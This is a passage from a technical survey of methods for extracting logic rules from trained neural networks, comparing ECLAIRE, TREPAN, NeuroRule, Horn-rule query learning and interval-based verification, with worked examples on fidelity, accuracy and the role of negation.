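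For one unit in the first layer of a network trained on small pictures of clothing, three values of β gave three rules. A 5-of-13 rule was wrong on 2.5% of inputs, a 3-of-4 rule on 4.3% and a single literal on 13%. Written out as ordinary rules, these are 1,287 rules, four rules and one. (The paper prints the errors as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but these are probably fractions, since elsewhere it gives an error of "0.013%" where its own table shows an accuracy of 98.7%.)

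Odense and d'Avila Garcez then compared three networks of the same shape trained on handwritten digits. Each had two convolutional layers, a layer of 128 units, and an output layer. The first network used ReLU units, which pass on positive sums and turn negative ones into 0. The second used tanh units, which squeeze every sum into the range from −1 to 1. For the third, they trained the hidden layers as an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. The lowest error they could reach in each layer was about the same for ReLU and tanh, but the rules for the tanh network were much simpler. In its second layer, rules with a complexity of 0.18 were wrong 6.6% of the time, and rules with a complexity of 0.048 were wrong 8.4% of the time. In both networks, the layer of 128 units was the hardest to describe. The researchers suspect that many of its inputs are individually too weak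 to belong in a rule but together strong enough to change the result.

The output layer was far easier, also in two further networks:

| Images | Complexity, β = 0 | Agreement, β = 0 | Complexity, β = 0.1 | Agreement, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.03 | 100% | 0.024 | 99.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 98.7% |
| Clothing | 0.28 | 99.3% | 0.06 | 98.8% |

For a unit with 128 inputs, a complexity of 0.7 corresponds to about 10²⁷ literals in ordinary rules, and a complexity of 0.06 to a little over 200. On the digits, then, a very large reduction in size lowers agreement by less than one percentage point. That agreement is less impressive than it looks if each output atom stands for one of ten digits, because the atom is then false about 90% of the time and a rule that never fires would agree that often. For the autoencoder network, by contrast, no rules of any complexity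 described the output layer accurately, although the paper's abstract counts autoencoders among the successes.

In a preliminary test, Odense and d'Avila Garcez replaced the output layer for the digits with their most complex rules and tried 1,000 images altered slightly to fool the network. The network got all of them wrong, while the rules got 376 right. So the rules and the network disagree on at least 37.6% of these images, compared with less than 1% of ordinary images.

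### How errors accumulate when layers are joined

The figures above describe each layer on its own. To test a layer, Odense and d'Avila Garcez fed its rules the network's actual activations instead of the output of the rules for the layer below, because errors would otherwise build up.

Suppose that the output rule h ← u, ¬v is exact, but that u and v are hidden units with approximate rules. If the rules for u are wrong on 2% of inputs and those for v on 3%, the joined rules for h can be wrong on as many as 5%. With ten such literals in a body, each wrong on 2% of inputs, the joined rules can be wrong on as many as 20%, and a further layer would add its own errors to these. These are worst cases, since a mistake about u does not change h while v is on. But the rules for h may also receive combinations of u and v that never occur in the network, and nobody has tested the rules on those combinations.

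Negation can also turn omissions into false alarms. If the rules for v miss some cases in which v is on, then ¬v holds when it should not, and h comes on when it should be off. This can happen even if the rules for hidden units are never wrong when they fire. Without negation, an omission in one layer could only cause omissions in the next.

The number of rules grows too. DeepRED and its faster successor REM-D work backwards from the output, replacing each condition in a rule with the rules for that condition one layer down. If a rule has two conditions, with N₁ and N₂ rules respectively, this produces N₁ · N₂ rules, one for each combination. With five conditions and ten rules for each, one rule becomes 100,000, and the number multiplies again at the next layer down.

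Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid both problems with a method called ECLAIRE, which replaces whole bodies instead of single conditions:

1. Run the training inputs through the network and record every hidden layer's activations and the network's answers.
2. For each hidden layer, fit a decision tree that predicts the answers from that layer's activations. Each branch is a rule, such as "if unit 3 is above 0.2 and unit 7 is at most 0.5, then class 1".
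3. For each of these rules, mark the training inputs for which its body holds, and fit a second tree that predicts the marks from the original inputs.
4. Turn each branch of the second tree that ends in "holds" into a rule for the same class.

Two rules whose bodies need N₁ and N₂ branches now yield N₁ + N₂ rules. No rule is more than two approximations away from the network, however many layers there are. The final rules come from all hidden layers and decide by majority vote, with a default class if none fires. They are therefore not a program in the earlier sense, where one rule is enough to establish its head. They also contain a good deal of implicit negation, because "x is at most 0.5" is the negation of "x is above 0.5".

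ECLAIRE and REM-D were tried on the same six problems, along with a decision tree fitted only to the network's answers. Each cell gives the accuracy and, in brackets, the average number of rules:

| Data set | Network | ECLAIRE | REM-D | Tree on answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial "exclusive or" | 96.6% | 91.8% (87) | 88.4% (3,337) | 52.6% (1) |
| Breast cancer, ER status | 97.9% | 94.1% (48) | 91.9% (1,573) | 92.7% (22) |
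| Breast cancer, tissue type | 91.2% | 88.9% (30) | 89.4% (71) | 87.9% (13) |
| MAGIC (gamma rays) | 86.3% | 84.6% (396) | 78.6% (3,617) | 82.8% (58) |
| MiniBooNE (neutrinos) | – | 91.4% (1,485) | 85.2% (1,183) | 91.5% (151) |
| Letters | 95% | 55.7% (1,219) | 4.2% (13,144) | 60.8% (468) |

(The paper gives 97.9% for the MiniBooNE network as well. This can't be right, because ECLAIRE's rules agree with that network on 94.6% of inputs and would then be at least 92.5% accurate.)

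ECLAIRE does better than REM-D on five of the six problems, usually with far fewer rules. On the sixth, tissue type, 91.3% of the tumours belong to one class, so always predicting that class would be more accurate than every method in the row, including the network. On MAGIC, the size of REM-D's rule sets varied between runs by more than their average size (3,617 ± 6,748), while ECLAIRE's stayed fairly steady (396 ± 75). Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute REM-D's variation to the multiplication, which magnifies small differences between trees.

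REM-D's 4.2% accuracy is about what guessing among 26 letters would give. Errors from joined layers may be one reason, but to finish in time, REM-D also had to leave any group of fewer than 30% of the training examples unsplit. Each letter makes up only about 4% of the examples, so such coarse trees could hardly tell the letters apart.

The last column is a harder test for decompositional extraction. The artificial problem has ten inputs, and the answer depends on whether exactly one of the first two is above 0.5. Neither input is informative alone, so the ordinary tree fails to find the pattern, but the hidden layers have already combined the two. ECLAIRE still uses 87 rules where four would be enough. On MAGIC, looking inside the network raises fidelity from 85.4% to 87.4% but takes almost seven times as many rules. On MiniBooNE the accuracy is almost the same, and on the letters the tree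 that ignores the hidden layers does better. A different tree-building algorithm raised both methods to about 86% on the letters, so much of the shortfall there came from how the trees were built.

### Bern2Edge

Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bern2Edge*, get by with far fewer rules on MAGIC, but they change the network first. They train a small network to imitate a larger one and give its units activation functions that can rise and fall several times. The turning points divide a unit's weighted sum into ranges. A condition in a rule states that the sum of one first-layer unit lies in one of these ranges:

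lower bound ≤ w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ ≤ upper bound

Such a condition has the same form as "at least k and not at least k + 1" in the parity network. Since the first layer works directly on the inputs, there are no layers to join. The later layers affect the rules only through the network's answers, which determine the class each rule predicts.

With this method, Gamal El-Din and colleagues reach 84.4% accuracy with 44 rules, while ECLAIRE reaches 84.6% with 396. Their rules have 1.86 conditions on average, compared with 3.82 for ECLAIRE. They also report higher fidelity, 91.8% against 89.4%. But ECLAIRE's own paper gives 87.4% for MAGIC, and 89.4% is its result for breast cancer tissue type. The two methods' fidelity figures also refer to different networks, so comparing 91.8% with either ECLAIRE figure is not very informative.

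The rule counts are also not directly comparable. An ECLAIRE condition compares one measurement with one number, while a Bern2Edge condition contains three weights and two bounds. Counting these numbers gives about 1,500 for ECLAIRE and 400 for Bern2Edge, so by this measure the Bern2Edge rules are about four times smaller, not nine. A shallow decision tree with up to 16 branches handles inputs that no rule covers, and the 44 rules do not seem to include it. A reader also has to judge a weighted sum of three measurements at once, which is a smaller version of the problem that made the original units hard to read.

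A network trained from scratch with the same activation functions, without the imitation step, gave 46 rules and 84.2%, so the small number of rules seems to come mainly from the activation functions. Someone who already has an ordinary network must therefore train a substitute before using the method, and the rules then describe the substitute. Other methods go further and train networks whose weights are themselves rules.

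## Extracting rules by querying the network, and checking them

Pedagogical extraction uses only a network's outputs, so it works on networks whose weights cannot be read. Full exploration queries every possible input, which soon becomes impractical as the input space grows. Other methods query only a sample, so their rules may not hold for the inputs they didn't query.

### Growing a tree from the network's answers

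Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, describe a network by means of a decision tree. Its inner nodes are tests on the input, its leaves are answers, and each branch is again a rule. Ordinary tree-building programs have a fixed set of examples, and every split divides it further, so the lowest tests may depend on very few examples. Craven and Shavlik's program, TREPAN, can create as many new examples as it needs, because the network can label any input. It works as follows:

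1. Run the network on the training examples and use its answers as the labels.
2. Choose the unfinished node with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network.
3. Generate random inputs that pass all the tests leading to this node, until there are at least 1,000 examples, and run the network on them.
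4. Find the single test that best separates the network's answers. Then try to improve it by turning it into an M-of-N test, adding one condition at a time.
5. Make a new branch a leaf if, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of its inputs get the same answer. Stop when the tree has 15 tests.

The "no" branches introduce negation. The test "at least 2 of {a, ¬b, c}" fails exactly when at least 2 of {¬a, b, ¬c} hold, so its "no" branch is also an M-of-N rule, with every literal negated.

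TREPAN draws the value of each input from that input's own distribution in the training data. Apart from the tests on the path, it ignores how inputs depend on each other. If pulse and temperature usually rise together, it will still query the network about patients with a high fever and a very slow pulse. Some of the tree's tests may then describe what the network does with cases that almost never occur.

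Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that builds trees directly from the training examples:

| Problem | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

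TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four problems, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. They were also smaller. For protein-coding DNA, C4.5 needed 155 tests on average, while TREPAN needed ten, which contained 36 conditions in total.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules and the network give the same answer. Accuracy is the share on which the rules give the correct answer. Rules that copied the network perfectly would have 100% fidelity and repeat all of the network's mistakes.

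The promoter row shows how far the two can diverge. The tree and the network disagree on 14.3% of the test examples, and the network is right 3 percentage points more often. Since there are only two classes, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so the network alone is right on about 8.7% of the examples and the tree alone on about 5.7%. The network is wrong on 9.4% in total, so the tree repeats only about 40% of the network's mistakes. For the votes in Congress, the same calculation gives 83%. The two trees are about equally accurate relative to their networks, but the Congress tree is much more useful for finding out where the network goes wrong.

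### Evolving rules to match a network

The difference also matters for NeuroRule (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026), a system built on an earlier program called EVOTER. NeuroRule searches for rules by artificial evolution. In each of 200 generations, it scores 100 rule sets by how often they agree with the network, then combines and mutates the better ones. A mutation may change a number in a condition, remove a condition or delete a whole rule. Conditions compare an input with a number or with another input. When several rules fire, each adds a weight to its class's total, and the system picks the class with the largest total. A default rule supplies the answer when no other rule fires.

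A second version also favours short rule sets. It discards a rule set if another is better on agreement or length and no worse on the other measure.

Kodavanti and colleagues trained networks on three sets of medical data, each time leaving out patients with extreme values and testing on them separately. These are the accuracies when the middle 80% of the data counted as typical. EVOTER's rules evolved to match the correct labels instead of the network:

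| Data and patients | Network | EVOTER | NeuroRule | NeuroRule, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, typical | 100% | 94.4% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Breast cancer, extreme | 75.9% | 89.2% | 90.9% | 92.5% |
| Heart disease, typical | 88.8% | 89.8% | 90.0% | 89.3% |
| Heart disease, extreme | 77.7% | 84.2% | 82.9% | 84.8% |
| Diabetes, typical | 74.9% | 72.7% | 72.0% | 72.4% |
| Diabetes, extreme | 69.2% | 67.9% | 70.0% | 69.8% |

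Favouring short rule sets cost almost no accuracy. The average number of conditions fell from 39 to 1.5 for breast cancer, from 132 to 7 for heart disease and from 103 to 5.8 for diabetes. (Kodavanti and colleagues write that NeuroRule's rule sets are consistently shorter than EVOTER's, but with the preference for short sets switched on, theirs are longer in three of nine comparisons.)

With other definitions of "typical" included, NeuroRule's rules without the length preference beat the network on extreme patients in seven of nine tests. Kodavanti and colleagues think this is because rules capture general principles and leave out noise. That may be so, but it also means the rules describe the network poorly for these patients. On the extreme breast cancer cases, the rules are right 15 percentage points more often than the network, so they disagree with it on at least 15% of cases. Their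 fidelity there is therefore at most 85%, and could be as low as 67%. For typical breast cancer patients, the network makes no mistakes, so the rules' fidelity and accuracy are both 94.7%. The paper reports no separate fidelity figures for the rest.

In a further experiment, the program used random inputs instead of the original data, drawing each value from its full range. The rules became less accurate. For breast cancer, with 95% of the data counted as typical, accuracy on typical patients fell from 89.9% to 82.4%. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the network gives poor outputs where it had no training data, and that the rules did worse because they were now matching those outputs too.

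### A difference that 1,000 tests can miss

Suppose that a network has 20 inputs, each on or off, and switches on h only when ten particular inputs are all on. Suppose also that extraction has produced no rule for h, so the rules always leave it off. The rules and the network then differ on 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs, because the other ten inputs can take any values. Fidelity is

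1 − 1,024/1,048,576 = 1 − 1/1,024 ≈ 99.9%,

although the rules contain nothing about when h comes on.

If we test 1,000 random inputs, the probability of missing the difference is

(1 − 1/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.38.

To have a 95% chance of finding a disagreement, we would need about 3,070 random tests. If the network switched on h only when all 20 inputs were on, we would need about 3.1 million, and trying every input once would take fewer tests. In general, if n random tests find no disagreement, we can be 95% confident only that the rules and the network disagree on less than about 3/n of inputs. For 1,000 tests this is 0.3%, three times the actual rate of disagreement in the example.

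The figure of 99.9% assumes that each input is on half the time. If each of the ten inputs is independently on 90% of the time, all ten are on in 35% of cases and fidelity falls to 65%. If each is on 10% of the time, the rules and the network differ once in ten billion cases. A fidelity figure therefore means little unless we know which inputs it was measured on. With TREPAN's settings, a branch can become a leaf even if up to 5% of its inputs are exceptions, so a difference of one in 1,024 would not prevent that.

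### Learning Horn rules from two kinds of query

Exact learning, a framework due to Dana Angluin, builds the search for such differences into the extraction. The learner can make two kinds of query. In a membership query, it submits one input and receives the answer. In an equivalence query, it submits a complete set of rules and receives either "yes" or a counterexample, an input on which the rules are wrong.

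An efficient algorithm of this kind exists for Horn rules. A Horn rule has no negated atoms in its body, and its head is either one atom or ⊥, which stands for "false", so ⊥ ← a, b means that a and b are never both true. Here the rules are conditions that an interpretation must meet, not a way to compute outputs from inputs, and the network has a single output that indicates whether it accepts the interpretation. For example, the rule c ← a, b excludes every interpretation in which a and b are true and c is not.

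Suppose there are four atoms, a to d, and the network rejects only {a, b} and {a, b, d}. The learner should find c ← a, b. One possible run is:

1. The learner starts with no rules, which accepts everything. The first counterexample is {a, b, d}, which the network rejects. The learner adds every rule with that body: c ← a, b, d and ⊥ ← a, b, d.
2. The next counterexample is {a, b, c, d}, which the network accepts. It breaks the rule with head ⊥, so the learner deletes that rule.
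3. The next is {a, b}, which the network rejects and the remaining rule allows. The learner takes the atoms that it shares with {a, b, d}, which are a and b, and confirms with a membership query that the network rejects {a, b}. This removes d from the body. The rules are now c ← a, b, d ← a, b and ⊥ ← a, b.
4. The last counterexample is {a, b, c}, which the network accepts. It breaks the second and third rules, and only c ← a, b is left.

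According to *Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries* (2018), the algorithm needs on the order of mn equivalence queries and m²n membership queries for m rules over n atoms. For ten rules over 20 atoms, that is 200 and 2,000 queries respectively, ignoring constant factors. The learner's ability to choose its queries matters because, according to *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026), no efficient algorithm can reliably find an approximately correct set of Horn rules from random examples alone, unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal, which most researchers believe they are not.

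The third step relies on a special property of Horn rules. If two interpretations satisfy a set of Horn rules, their intersection (the atoms true in both) satisfies it too. If a rule's body holds in the intersection, it holds in both interpretations, so the rule's head is true in both and therefore in the intersection.

Most networks do not have this property. Suppose a network requires "b or c". It accepts {b}, {c} and {b, c} and rejects ∅. But {b} and {c} have no atoms in common, so any Horn rules that accept both must also accept ∅. The closest Horn description of this network therefore has no rules and omits the network's only requirement. With negation, the single rule c ← ¬b would express that requirement.

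The algorithm above would never finish on this network. When it learns that the network rejects ∅, it adds b ←, c ← and ⊥ ←. The counterexamples {b} and {c} then remove all three, and ∅ is a counterexample again. Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*, solve this by keeping a separate list of rejected interpretations that no Horn rule can exclude. Their algorithm always finishes and returns the Horn envelope, the strongest set of Horn rules that hold for the network. If the network also forbids a, the envelope contains ⊥ ← a and lacks only "b or c". The number of queries can be exponential when the list of rejected interpretations is long. They also prove that an algorithm that learns every envelope quickly could learn arbitrary propositional formulas quickly, which researchers consider hard.

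Persia and Ozaki (2022), in *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks with Partial Interpretations*, double the atoms to recover part of what Horn rules lose. For each atom b they add another, here called not-b, and the rule ⊥ ← b, not-b. The rule c ← not-b is then a Horn rule. They call this form of negation "weak" because "b or not-b" is not a Horn rule, so b and not-b can both be false, and then c does not follow. They also let atoms be unknown, since medical records often have gaps. A partial interpretation satisfies the rules if the gaps can be filled without breaking any rule.

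They tested this on the records of 165 liver cancer patients, which gave 204 atoms after doubling. They turned the records into Horn rules and trained a network to recognise whether random partial interpretations satisfied them. The network's target was therefore close to Horn by design, and the network was not trained to predict survival from real cases. The extracted rules agreed with the network on 94.2% of test inputs (fidelity) and with the original rules on 90.8% (accuracy). A decision tree built from similar queries agreed slightly more often with the original rules (91.6%) but took 120 hours instead of 60. Twenty of the extracted rules matched original rules. The extracted rules are hard to read because each body has about 40 atoms.

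### Horn rules from language models

Blum and her co-authors applied Horn learning to four language models from the BERT and RoBERTa families, which can fill in missing words. They gave the models sentences of the form "___ was born [period] in [continent] and is a [occupation]". Each interpretation also specified the person's gender, and counted as accepted if the model filled the blank with a pronoun of that gender.

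With up to 200 equivalence queries, the same five rules appeared in all ten runs for every model. One was ⊥ ← nurse, male. The other four paired female with priest, mathematician, footballer or banker in the body. One of the RoBERTa models, for example, gave "she" a probability of 79% and "he" 7% for a male nurse born in Germany in 1905. The two smaller models had no such rules against male dancers, singers or fashion designers, and Blum and colleagues conclude that the bias against women is more widespread. They cite earlier findings that the tense of such a sentence can change the results, so the rules may not hold for other wordings.

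Each run with 200 queries took between 12 and 16 hours. Since a sentence contains at most one period, one continent and one occupation, there are only 660 different sentences, including those where any of the three is unknown. It would have been possible to try them all here.

Nobody can answer an equivalence query for a large network directly. Both Persia and Ozaki and Blum and her co-authors therefore replace it with random tests and count the rules as correct if the tests find no disagreement. This is the kind of test that can miss the ten-input case above. Persia and Ozaki cite a general bound on the sample size needed for an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ:

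(1/ε) · log₂(|H|/δ),

where |H| is the number of different rule sets that the learner could return. For Horn rules over 20 atoms, log₂|H| is about 185,000, so an error of at most 1% would require over 18 million tests, far more than there are complete interpretations. The bound is so large because it covers every possible Horn rule set at once. It takes far fewer tests to check one finished rule set on fresh inputs. With 204 atoms, Persia and Ozaki had to use a much smaller sample than the bound requires. Similar work on decision trees for BERT-based classifiers, *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024), gives a bound for trees that are still wrong on some of the sampled examples.

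### Proving a rule with intervals

Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, proves rules instead of testing them on samples. His method, validity interval analysis, needs the network's weights, so it isn't purely pedagogical. But the rules it checks concern only inputs and outputs, and no hidden unit needs to have a meaning. To check a rule, it proceeds as follows:

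1. Give each input in the rule's body the range that the body allows, and every other unit its full range.
2. Assume that the rule is wrong, and restrict the output to values that count as off.
3. Going forward, work out the smallest and largest sum that each unit can receive, and narrow its range accordingly.
4. Going backward, remove values from the earlier ranges that are not compatible with the later ones.
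5. Repeat. If a range becomes empty, no input can satisfy the body and leave the output off, which proves the rule.

Take the earlier unit h, with a weight of 2 from each of a, b and c, a weight of −3 from d, and a threshold of 3. To check h ← a, b, ¬d, we set a and b to 1 and d to 0, and let c range from 0 to 1. The sum is then between 4 and 6. Since h is off only when the sum is at most 3, the rule is correct. For h ← a, b, where d can also vary, the sum is 4 + 2c − 3d. This is at most 3 only if d is at least 1/3. The range of d shrinks but does not become empty, so we have no proof. The rule is in fact wrong, since h is off when d is on and c is off.

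Intervals can also find the difference that 1,000 random tests are likely to miss. Suppose h has a weight of 1 from each of its ten inputs and a threshold of 9.5, and we want to check whether h is always off. If h were on, the sum would be more than 9.5. Any nine inputs add at most 9, so the remaining one must be above 0.5. The only cases left to try are therefore those with all ten inputs on.

Thrun tried the method on a network that had learned how the position of a robot arm depends on the angles of its joints. He wanted rules for which positions were safe and which would drive the arm into the table. His program started from a single position and widened the ranges of joint angles step by step while it could still prove the rule. One of its rules was that the arm is safe if the second joint is at 90.5 degrees or less and the third at 27.3 degrees or less. This rule covers 17.1% of all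 positions. On average, ten rules covered 30.2% of the positions, 100 covered 47.8%, and 10,000 covered 84.4%. Thrun also writes that 11 rules are enough for more than half, which does not fit these figures. The boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved, so no finite number of rules of this form can cover every position. TREPAN's trees, by comparison, give an answer for every input, but that answer is not guaranteed to match the network's.

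The method also fails to prove some correct rules, because it examines each layer of weights separately. Suppose an input x feeds two hidden units. As x goes from 0 to 1, one rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and the other falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so they always add up to 1. A second input y feeds another such pair. An output unit that adds up all four always receives exactly 2 and, with a threshold of 1.5, is always on. But the method treats the four values as independent numbers between 0.1 and 0.9, which can add up to as little as 0.4. Assuming that the sum is at most 1.5 doesn't narrow any of the four ranges, so the method finds no contradiction and the proof fails. It succeeds if we split x and y at 0.5 and check the four combinations separately. Thrun describes a search that splits rules in this way, but every split adds more cases to check. He also writes that "neural networks are their own best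 description" and doubts that compact and accurate rules exist for every network.

### How hard it is to check a rule

Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, shows that the difficulty is not specific to Thrun's method. He considers networks of ReLU units and four types of rule:

- propositional rules, which restrict single inputs and outputs to ranges
- oblique rules, which can also restrict weighted sums of them
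- M-of-N rules
- monotonicity rules, which state that increasing certain quantities never takes away a given answer

For each type, deciding whether a rule holds for every input is co-NP-complete. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is based on a counterexample. "Complete" means the problem is at least as hard as every problem in co-NP, so a fast algorithm for it could be used to solve all of them quickly. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most researchers believe none exists.

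The proof uses 3SAT, a well-known hard problem. It asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause of a formula such as

(a or b or ¬c) and (¬a or ¬b or c).

Wurm translates the formula into a network of ReLU units with inputs between 0 and 1, but the idea is easier to follow with threshold units. Each clause becomes a hidden unit that computes "or". For the first clause, the weights are 1, 1 and −1 and the threshold is −0.5, so the unit is off only when a and b are off and c is on. The output unit computes "and" over all clauses. The counterexamples to the rule "the output is never on" are then exactly the choices of values that satisfy the formula. In the example, switching on a, b and c turns on both hidden units and therefore the output, so the rule is wrong and the formula can be satisfied. Anyone who could quickly check such rules for all networks could also quickly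 solve 3SAT.

The rule in this argument is very simple, and all the difficulty comes from the network, but the difficulty can also come from the rule instead. For networks with on/off units, Wurm puts the formula into the body of a rule whose head is always false. Whatever the network does, this rule holds only if nothing can satisfy its body.

Wurm shows that the problem is no harder than co-NP by describing a short proof that a counterexample exists. The proof lists which ReLU units are active and on which side of each bound in the rule the input and output lie. Once these are fixed, the remaining conditions are linear inequalities, which a computer can solve quickly. Finding the right list is the hard part, since 100 ReLU units have up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive units.

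Wurm writes that he knows of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, but Thrun's method from the 1990s does this. Unless every problem in co-NP is easy, no method can be fast on every network and also decide every rule correctly. Thrun's method leaves some correct rules unproven, and random testing accepts some wrong ones. This limit applies to the worst case, and checking is often easy in particular cases. For a single threshold unit, for example, the worst-case test from subset search takes one addition.

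Wurm shows that it is at least as hard to check whether a whole set of rules contains contradictions, or whether it determines an output for every input. His result on monotonicity rules also matters for negation, because it means there is no known way to tell quickly, in the worst case, whether a network is monotone, and so whether its rules can do without negated atoms.

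## Negated inputs and when rules can do without them

A network has a one-step equivalent definite program, whose rules contain no negated inputs, exactly when its input-output function is monotone. A network with many negative weights may still compute a monotone function.

### Monotone functions and definite programs

A network N is monotone if f_N(I) ⊆ f_N(J) whenever I ⊆ J. Lehmann and colleagues give both halves of the argument linking this condition to definite programs.

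Suppose first that a definite program P is equivalent to N, and that h is on for the input I. Then P has a rule for h whose body atoms all belong to I. If J contains I, these atoms also belong to J. The body has no negated atoms, so the extra inputs in J cannot stop the rule from firing, and h is on for J too. Hence N is monotone.

If N is monotone, full exploration can leave out the negated atoms and still produce a program P with T_P = f_N. For every interpretation I and every h in f_N(I), P contains a rule with head h and the atoms of I as its body. On an input J, the rules written for J derive every atom in f_N(J). No other atom is derived, because any rule that fires on J was written for some I contained in J, and since N is monotone, the rule's head is also in f_N(J).

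This procedure produces far too many rules, but Lehmann and colleagues reduce the number by going through the interpretations in order of size, starting from ∅, and writing a rule for h only if no earlier rule for h fires. Take the program with the rules A ← B, A ← C, D and A ← E, F. Over its six atoms, A is on in 46 of the 64 interpretations, so the original procedure writes 46 rules for A. With the change, {B} gives the first rule, {C, D} and {E, F} give the other two, and these three rules cover the remaining 43 cases. The result is also the unique smallest definite program for the network. If we know that no body needs more than three atoms, we can stop after the interpretations with three atoms. For 20 atoms, this takes 1,351 queries instead of 1,048,576.

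A network has no equivalent definite program if one of its outputs is on for some input and off for a larger input that contains all the same atoms. For example, the two-atom network switches p on for ∅ and off for {p}, so any equivalent program must contain negation. If such a pair of inputs exists, there is also one that differs in a single atom. When the missing atoms are added to the smaller input one at a time, the output starts on and ends off, so it must go off at one of these steps.

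One can also apply the test to each output separately. In the two-atom network, the output q is on exactly when the input p is on. Lehmann and colleagues therefore replace the rules q ← p, ¬q and q ← p, q with the single rule q ← p. Only the output p, which is on when the two inputs are equal, needs negation.

### Renaming an input

The threshold unit h from the section on weights has a weight of 2 on each of a, b and c, a weight of −3 on d, and a threshold of 3. It is not monotone, because turning d on can switch it off. Any definite program over a, b, c and d is wrong on at least 4 of the 16 inputs. There are four ways to have at least two of a, b and c on, and in each of them h is on when d is off, and off when d is on. Turning d on can't switch off a definite program's output, so the program gets at least one input wrong in each of these four pairs.

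A new name for the input removes this problem. Let d′ = 1 − d, so that d′ is on exactly when d is off. Substituting 1 − d′ for d gives

2a + 2b + 2c − 3d > 3

2a + 2b + 2c − 3 + 3d′ > 3

2a + 2b + 2c + 3d′ > 6.

The weight has changed sign, and the threshold has risen by 3, the size of the weight. All weights are now positive, so the unit is monotone in a, b, c and d′. The weights of d′ and any two of a, b and c add up to 7, which is enough, but those of a, b and c without d′ add up to only 6, which is not enough. The rules are the three that subset search found, with d′ in place of ¬d.

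The same step works for every negative weight on a single threshold unit, so renaming inputs can remove them all. *Extracting Propositional Logic Programs From Neural Networks* (Mayer-Eichberger, 2006) uses this step with inputs of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. The negation of x is then −x, and the threshold doesn't change because w · x = (−w) · (−x).

In a network with hidden layers, the signs of the weights along a path determine whether an input helps or hurts the output through that path. If the number of negative weights is even, switching the input on can only help, and if it is odd, switching the input on can only hurt. This assumes that no unit's activation falls when its sum rises, which is true of threshold, ReLU and tanh units but not of the units in Bern2Edge. If all paths from an input to an output help, the input can keep its name. If all of them hurt, we rename it. If some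 help and others hurt, the signs alone don't determine the overall effect. In the two-atom network, for example, the input q reaches the output q through unit C with a negative weight and through unit D with a positive one, but the two effects cancel and the output doesn't depend on q.

Two outputs may need different names for the same input if their rules are to avoid negation. Lehmann and colleagues trained a small network on made-up data about the Loch Ness monster. Under the rules behind the data, the monster is immortal if it is a fairy-tale creature and an animal if it is not. Renaming the "fairy-tale creature" input to mean the opposite would remove the negation from the rule for "animal" but add one to the rule for "immortal".

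### Exclusive or

For some functions, no choice of names is enough even for one output. "Exclusive or" switches on h when exactly one of a and b is on:

- h ← a, ¬b
- h ← ¬a, b

Turning a on turns h on when b is off, but turns h off when b is on, so h is not monotonic in a. Renaming a, so that the atom stands for its negation, only changes which of the two cases breaks monotonicity, and renaming b only exchanges the cases. The rules therefore need each input in both plain and negated form. Whichever names we choose, a definite program is right on at most three of the four input combinations.

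Since each input of a single threshold unit has only one weight, and so only one sign, the conflict arises only when a network combines several units. Mayer-Eichberger's main example is a three-layer network with three inputs and an output that is on unless all three inputs are equal. With the inputs renamed a, b and c, and the output h, his shortest program for it is:

- h ← ¬a, c
- h ← b, ¬c
- h ← a, ¬b

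Each input appears once plain and once negated, yet the function is as symmetrical and easy to describe as "at least two of three", which needs no negation.

### Two atoms for each input

If the rules may need both a and ¬a, we can give each input two atoms from the start: a, which is true when the input is on, and a′, which is true when it is off. "Exclusive or" then has the definite rules h ← a, b′ and h ← a′, b. This works for every function, because full exploration produces a rule for each combination of input values that switches on h, and we can replace every ¬a in those rules with a′.

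This is consistent with the theorem that definite programs compute only monotone functions. With n input variables, every possible input now makes exactly n atoms true, one from each pair, so no input's set of true atoms contains another's. Monotonicity only restricts a function when one set contains another, so any function on these inputs satisfies it. Persia and Ozaki relied on the same doubling when they extracted Horn rules.

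The negation now happens before the program for h receives its input. Something has to switch on a′ when a is off, and written as a rule, this step would be a′ ← ¬a. The program is definite only because it doesn't include this step.

Doubling the inputs also requires more weights. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) criticizes an earlier design, whose units compute "and" and "or", because it needs twice as many weights to use negated inputs. The paper's own units use one weight for both an input and its negation.

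There is a less obvious cost, which appears even for a very simple function. Let h be on exactly when a is on, whatever b does. One definite program for this is h ← a. Another has two rules, h ← a, b and h ← a, b′. They compare as follows:

| Atoms that are true | h ← a | h ← a, b and h ← a, b′ |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | on | on |
| a, b′ | on | on |
| a′, b | off | off |
| a′, b′ | off | off |
| a | on | off |
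| a, a′ | on | off |

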